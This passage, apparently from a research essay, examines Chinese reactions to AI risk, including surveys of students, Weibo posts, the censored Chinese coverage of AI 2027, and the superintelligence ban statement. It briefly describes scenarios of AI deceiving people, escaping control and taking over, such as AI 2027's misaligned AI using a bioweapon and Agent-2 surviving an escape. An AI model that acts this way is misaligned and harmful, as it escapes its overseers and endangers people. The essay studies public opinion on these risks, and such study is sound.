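Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says he has thought about AGI since 2016, but he began speaking publicly about safety more recently. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. A paper written when o1 was new sorts safety methods into three layers. The lowest makes a model approximately aligned, the next lets people intervene in how it works, and the highest has the model reflect on its own values. Some of the methods listed, such as "scalable oversight", are more research goals than working methods. Zhou later called for a move from making AI safe to making "safe AI". His laboratory built a model called SafeWork-R1 under this slogan, but its training was largely standard. Unlike BAAI, the laboratory has become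 one of China's main centres of safety research.

All three scientists thought loss of control was possible, and none called for an end to AI development. It is unknown how many people on Zhihu or WeChat agreed with them.

### The "faith gap"

Some observers think China and Silicon Valley differ mainly in whether people believe AGI is coming. Afra, the interviewer in *Topology of "China AI"*, told the anonymous engineer H in 2025 that few people in China really believed in AGI, by which she meant superintelligence, and that founders used the word to gain prestige and government subsidies. H agreed "completely". He could name only one person in the industry who was truly committed to AGI, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, and he blamed this on a culture that does not cultivate "technological faith".

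If they are right, much of the indifference to AI risk comes from not expecting superintelligence. But they spoke a year or more after the debates of 2023 and 2024, and mainly about founders and executives. Huang had been writing since 2015 about machines that surpass people. H also said that practitioners in late 2022 and 2023 "hadn't yet developed" the anxiety about AI doom that existed by the time of the interview, which suggests that some of them had developed it since. Some people also believe in AGI without fearing it, such as the American accelerationists.

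Afra also asked whether Zhihu was China's LessWrong. H said "absolutely", but added that Zhihu lacks the kind of community that keeps an argument going. Afra thought Zhihu closer to 4chan, an American forum notorious for its crude posts. She complained of its "industrial party", users who see manufacturing power as the answer to every problem. Both were judging the quality of debate and did not estimate how often Zhihu users discuss AI risk or what they conclude, so their comparison is not evidence of whether Zhihu's users take the danger less seriously than LessWrong's.

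Ma Qianzu, one of the best-known voices of that industrial party, though he rejects the label, has a different reason for not dwelling on AGI. He is a self-described Marxist whose show on the video site Bilibili has two million subscribers. In *First, Dig the Latrines*, a 2026 interview, he told Afra that existing AI could already displace 99% of people, so it hardly mattered whether AGI arrived in 2026 or 2036, or at all. He expects humanity to split between a minority that can use AI and a majority with no economic role, and thinks the world may be only 24 months from rupture. Afra likened him to Western doomers who expect AGI so soon that they cannot plan for the long term. Ma shares only their short horizon. He fears that people will lose their livelihoods to those who own and use the machines, not that the machines will escape control.

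### What 1,028 students thought

*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, April 2024) polled 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University through online forums open only to current students. More students opposed than supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large-scale AI work, whereas American polls had found majorities in favour.

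| Poll | Respondents | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvino and Li, April 2024 | Students at two elite Chinese universities | 35.16% | 43.29% |
| YouGov, 2023 | US respondents | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US adults | 51% | 25% |

The gap of 16 to 26 percentage points does not measure a difference between China and the United States. Students at China's two leading universities are younger and better educated than the average American adult, and many may hope to work in AI. YouGov asked about certain kinds of AI development. Rethink Priorities told its respondents about the pause letter and the technology leaders who had signed it, which may have raised support. The American polls were also taken in 2023, when the letter was news, and the students answered a year later. The students' support was close to the 33% in the Center for Long-term AI's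 2023 survey, but that sample was also self-selected.

When the question was worded identically, however, the students were more worried than US adults. Rethink Priorities asked US adults how much they worried about AI's effects on their daily lives, and 72% said little or not at all. Corvino and Li asked the students the same question and classed 49.12% as unconcerned.

The students were less worried about extinction. Only 17.32% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 63.71% disagreed. When they ranked the most likely causes of human extinction, they put misaligned AI last, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also put AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so this ranking is not unique to China. Yet when the students ranked the risks of AI, existential risk received the second-highest number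 of first-place votes, behind surveillance. These answers are compatible, because someone can think a disaster is unlikely and still count it among the worst things a technology could do.

Half the students expected AI to become more intelligent than humans one day. Only 17.32% saw a threat to humanity, so at least 32% of the whole sample expected such machines without agreeing that they were a threat. Doubts about whether AGI is possible cannot explain this group's answers. They may have trusted engineers or the state to keep control, but the survey had no question about this. Most respondents supported government regulation (85.3%) and disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States (60.7%). Both answers match official policy, and respondents had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, so some may have said what seemed prudent.

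### Existential concerns on Weibo

The largest collection of posts from these months comes from Weibo, where posts are shorter than on Zhihu and WeChat and spread quickly. Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, analysed 20,037 posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025, using software to sort them by topic and emotion. Institutions wrote mostly about complying with rules, while ordinary users wrote with satire, outrage and anxiety about misinformation, plagiarism and who counts as the author of a work. Posts that raised "existential or justice-oriented concerns" drew up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts in line with official policy.

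This does not show that Weibo users were worried about extinction. The category combines two concerns, and a post in it could as easily be about unfair treatment of artists as about superintelligence. The figure is also a maximum, and it may reflect who was posting more than what they wrote about. Accounts with a gold V, which Weibo gives to individuals with large followings, averaged 117.95 likes per post, while those with a blue V, which marks organisations, averaged 16.09. The campaign that Zhang singles out for its reach, with 2.3 billion views, was about students using AI to cheat.

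## 2025: how AI 2027 and the call to ban superintelligence were received

In April 2025 Chinese readers got a much more detailed story of how people might lose control of AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its models to help build the next. DeepCent, its Chinese rival, has less computing power, and Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. Signs emerge that the AI has the wrong goals, but neither country wants to slow down and fall behind. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, a small American committee slows the work, aligns the AI just in time and negotiates with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

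Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors presented AI 2027 as a prediction, not a recommendation. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but in November 2025 they added a note saying their median forecasts had been somewhat later.

### What AI Era left out

AI Era's summary of 4 April, which Sina Finance and The Paper also carried, was less cautious. In its headline, AI Era said that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and that humans would become "NPCs", background characters in a video game. The table compares the first part of the original timeline with AI Era's version, as translated in *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*.

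| Period | *AI 2027* | AI Era |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents appear but are unreliable | No entry |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds record data centres to beat China and its American rivals | The world's most expensive AI is born |
| Early 2026 | AI speeds up research, and OpenBrain worries that China could steal its model | Programming becomes automated |
| Mid-2026 | "China Wakes Up" | No entry |
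| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs | AI replaces some jobs |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain trains Agent-2, which might be able to survive if it escaped | No entry |

AI Era's timeline goes straight from early to late 2026 and continues to December 2027 without mentioning China. In AI 2027's mid-2026 entry, which it leaves out, China's leader starts to nationalise AI research, and party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan. The intelligence agencies plan to steal a model from OpenBrain, and the party's leaders wonder whether to steal the current model now or wait for a better one.

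Besides China, AI Era also left out the unreliable agents of mid-2025. It dated Agent-2's creation to March 2027, although in AI 2027 OpenBrain is already training it in January. Haste or lack of space may therefore explain some of the gaps.

AI Era's timeline still included the warning about losing control. According to its last entry, people have only a few months left to control their own future. But the timeline omitted the original's explanation of why nobody stops, which is that each side takes risks because it fears the other. Readers who saw only this version would have missed the part of the argument about China's own choices.

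AI Era also called some of the forecasters' views extreme and ended its article with criticism from the AI researcher Ali Farhadi and the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. Roose's column, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), opens with Chinese spies who have stolen America's AI secrets. If AI Era's editors took the criticism from that column, they would have seen this opening.

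### What Zhihu users objected to

Discussion of AI 2027 on Zhihu centred on the spying and the AI race in its scenario. The LessWrong researchers report that the site locked the thread after accepting it as a trending post, which does not suggest a political reason for the lock. They summarised the thread and named five of the people who answered, so the number of users who held each view is unknown.

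Some critics objected to the forecast itself. Hu Yiming accepted that AI might progress quickly but questioned the scenario's assumptions about how hard alignment is. He also warned against developing AGI behind closed doors, as OpenBrain does in the scenario, a concern that would apply even if the dates were right. Zhang Shengwu thought the forecasters had not fully considered how political instability and human behaviour could upset the timeline.

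Other users questioned the motives behind AI 2027. Two dismissed the scenario as "semi-science fiction" and suggested that it might be meant to influence American policy. Many resented China's role as the antagonist. One asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when, by this user's figure, Chinese immigrants made up 28% of the company. A few responded with nationalism of their own and wanted Beijing to take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States.

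A bad motive would not make the forecast false, and the charge fits *Situational Awareness* (2024) better. In that essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued for an American AI project modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb. Hu placed *AI 2027* within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" around OpenAI, but in that scenario racing ahead destroys humanity. The users still had some grounds for complaint, since even the hopeful ending leaves the United States with the stronger AI.

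One user, Arima Kana, remained critical but took the scenario more seriously because Kokotajlo had been right before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had predicted US controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, his co-author Scott Alexander compares the forecast to a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. Alexander is not a neutral judge, and the AI Futures Project says the forecast also got many things wrong. Still, past accuracy is some evidence of how well someone predicts, unlike a suspected wish to influence Washington.

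### Two studies, two impressions

The LessWrong researchers found mixed opinions and low engagement in their nine items, most published between 4 and 7 April. A year later Duff, a British diplomat on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, described wide readership and sympathetic engagement. He drew on 61 sources about four essays, which attracted very different amounts of attention.

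| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | The United States should keep its lead through a national AI project | 13 |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 |
| *AI 2027* | A US–China race leads to superintelligence | More than 20 |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Powerful AI brings several dangers that people can defend against | More than 20 |

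Duff estimated that *AI 2027* had probably reached more than a million Chinese readers. That is compatible with most of what the earlier researchers found. Several of their items had few views, such as a post on the developer site Juejin with 24 and a subtitled podcast extract with 844. They had no readership figures for AI Era's article on Sina Finance or The Paper, where the largest audiences may have been. Their conclusion that engagement was low "across the board" does not fit their own sample, which included the Zhihu thread with 155,480 views. Duff also had another year of material, and by then Zhihu threads on the scenario had nearly 200,000 views.

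The difference in opinion may come partly from how the researchers counted. If Duff counted a Zhihu thread, which contains dozens of views, as one source, it would weigh no more than a news summary with no view. With 85% of his sources classed as neutral, only about nine took a position, and Duff does not say how many of those agreed with the essays.

His case for sympathy therefore depends on examples. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front has already gone over a cliff. AI Era described Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and author of *The Adolescence of Technology*, as "gentle and elegant", although he supports American controls on chip exports to China. The Zhihu comment shows real alarm, but AI Era's editors could admire Amodei without accepting his argument. Summaries can also attract readers for reasons other than sympathy. *Situational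 Awareness* had a second wave of coverage about a year after publication because of the returns on Aschenbrenner's hedge fund.

The two studies agree more about China than their conclusions suggest. Duff found that 60% of the sources on *AI 2027* mentioned US–China competition. The LessWrong researchers' descriptions indicate that at least five of their nine items, or 56%, covered the race or China's part in the story. AI Era's timeline was therefore influential but not typical, though Duff adds that most mentions of competition were brief.

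The share was only 18% for *The Adolescence of Technology*, compared with 43% for all 61 sources. Amodei's essay covers several separate risks, so China is much easier to leave out of it than out of a story about a race with China. Amodei also names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat, which made his passages on China more dangerous to print.

### Why the passages on China disappeared

Besides self-censorship and editors' guesses about what would bore readers, a house policy or an instruction from the state could explain the cuts.

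The evidence for a general state instruction is weak. The English originals appear to be freely accessible in mainland China, and posts that mentioned the race stayed up on Zhihu and Weibo. On Tencent News, a large portal, the blogger Liu Pangpang kept the line about China waking up and joked that it already had. AI Era's version without China appeared on three platforms, but Sina Finance and The Paper republished it after AI Era had made the cuts. An order to particular outlets remains possible.

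The fact that the website is not blocked does not prove that officials tolerate it, either. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one reader suggested that the censors had simply not seen it, and another wrote that they often take months to block even popular new sites. A third thought a sophisticated censor might distinguish between predicting a disaster and advocating one.

Readers' interests explain some omissions. A columnist for Business Weekly in Taiwan, where mainland censors have no power, posted the text of a column on *AI 2027* under the LessWrong study. The column warns about governments and companies racing to outpace competitors, but the columnist had only a few hundred words and didn't name China as one of them or mention the stolen model. The LessWrong researchers also suspected censorship of the podcast extract because the uploader left out the later parts on China and misalignment.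 But the extract was the first 46 minutes of a three-hour conversation, so the uploader may just have stopped early.

Duff found that Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial outlet, translated almost all of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Lack of interest cannot explain changes this precise, because an editor worried about boring readers would have no reason to cut a single paragraph or disguise a name. The changes point to self-censorship or a house policy, but it is hard to tell which from outside.

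The small Juejin post also fits this explanation, because a blogger with 24 readers had less to lose than a publication with millions. The blogger called *AI 2027* a science-fiction article and then retold the plot faithfully, including the theft and the parts about Taiwan.

An editor may also have had a commercial motive for removing the theft. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought repeated talk of stealing models would strike Chinese readers as more "China bad" noise and put them off the rest. The editor could have been trying to avoid the anger seen on Zhihu as well as trouble with the authorities.

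### The statement against superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". This went further than the six-month pause requested in 2023, because the ban had no end date. The statement has since gathered 71,390 signatures.

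The best-known Chinese signatory was Andrew Yao (姚期智) of Tsinghua University, whom the Future of Life Institute listed in its newsletter alongside Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. According to MIRI, Yao had previously warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. An anonymous English-language blog post, *Over 1,000 Public Figures Sign Petition* (2025), also names Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua. Both men had already helped Bengio and Stuart Russell start a series of international AI safety meetings in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

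The campaign to ban superintelligence was aimed mainly at Americans. Its launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, credited to Hardin (2026), named no Chinese signatory among its celebrities and experts. Its evidence about public opinion was an American poll in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable.

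Chinese online reactions are poorly documented, and no study seems to have covered responses on Zhihu or WeChat. One anonymous blogger supported the call to ban superintelligence and praised the Chinese signatories for taking it beyond national divisions. The blogger described the ban as a "pause" that would end once scientists agreed, but left out the condition about public support. The post doesn't show that its writer was in China.

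State media gave space to the appeal. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried extracts from Zeng Yi's interview with a commentator from People's Daily, the party's main newspaper. Zeng said that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, and that it was better to slow down. He expected reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers, to fail for superintelligence. China Daily noted that the views were not necessarily its own. Zeng also praised official Chinese initiatives on AI governance, which may have made his warning easier to publish.

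Zeng now described superintelligence as a lifelike, conscious entity and hoped that it would develop empathy and morality. In 2023 he had stressed that existing models had no self. His remedy seems to require that a system be conscious, although his argument about small errors in its goals does not. In the TMTPost interview *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, the head of a Chinese technology outlet asked Geoffrey Hinton whether an agent that plans, remembers and improves itself was showing an early form of consciousness. He replied that agency and consciousness were best kept separate. He still thought a superintelligence might take over, and he proposed making it care about people as a mother cares for a baby.

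### A Chinese calm?

Jan Krikke, responding in Asia Times to the call to ban superintelligence, argued that such alarm was mainly Western. He said that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions treat intelligence as part of nature, not a rival to humanity, so Chinese thinkers see technology as an extension of human order. He attributed their calm to trust that institutions could steer AI as they had steered industrialisation.

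Krikke may be right about official priorities, but he cites no surveys or online discussions. An ancient tradition also cannot easily explain why Yao and Zeng are alarmed while other Chinese scholars are not. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes Chinese AI researchers, especially younger ones, as familiar with predictions of doom and often active on X and other foreign platforms. Trust in institutions is a more plausible explanation than philosophy. It would fit the views of the Tsinghua and Peking University students, who strongly supported regulation but mostly did not expect AI to threaten humanity.

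The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) offers better evidence of optimism. It cites a KPMG survey in which 69% of people in China, but only 35% of Americans, said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. The reporter, Vivian Wang, pointed to free and useful products, government promotion, national pride and decades of technology improving people's lives. Some parents told reporters that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not allow harmful ones.

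This does not show that China has no "doomers", since someone can expect more good than harm from AI and still think that a superintelligence might escape control. Most of the article is about films, jobs and everyday products, and it mentions neither Yao nor Zeng. It also reports that censors removed posts about crashes involving self-driving vehicles, so public optimism may be less widespread than it appears. It quotes Afra Wang on the link between technology and social mobility, whose impressions also support the idea of a "faith gap".

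Online interest in Western warnings lasted into 2026. According to Duff, AI Era summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared in January, and Zhihu threads about it reached nearly 280,000 views, more than those on *AI 2027*. The cuts also continued. Amodei's essay was the one that Wall Street News and the headhunting firm changed.

Some writers had done more than summarise. On 24 February the venture capitalist Bob Chen used his WeChat account to publish *The 2028 Chinese Intelligence Crisis*, a "China edition" of an American scenario about an AI crisis in 2028. Chen rewrote the scenario to centre on China, which AI Era had left out of its account of *AI 2027*. The Chinese title calls Chen's piece a doomsday (末日) simulation, the same word that AI Era had used for *AI 2027*.
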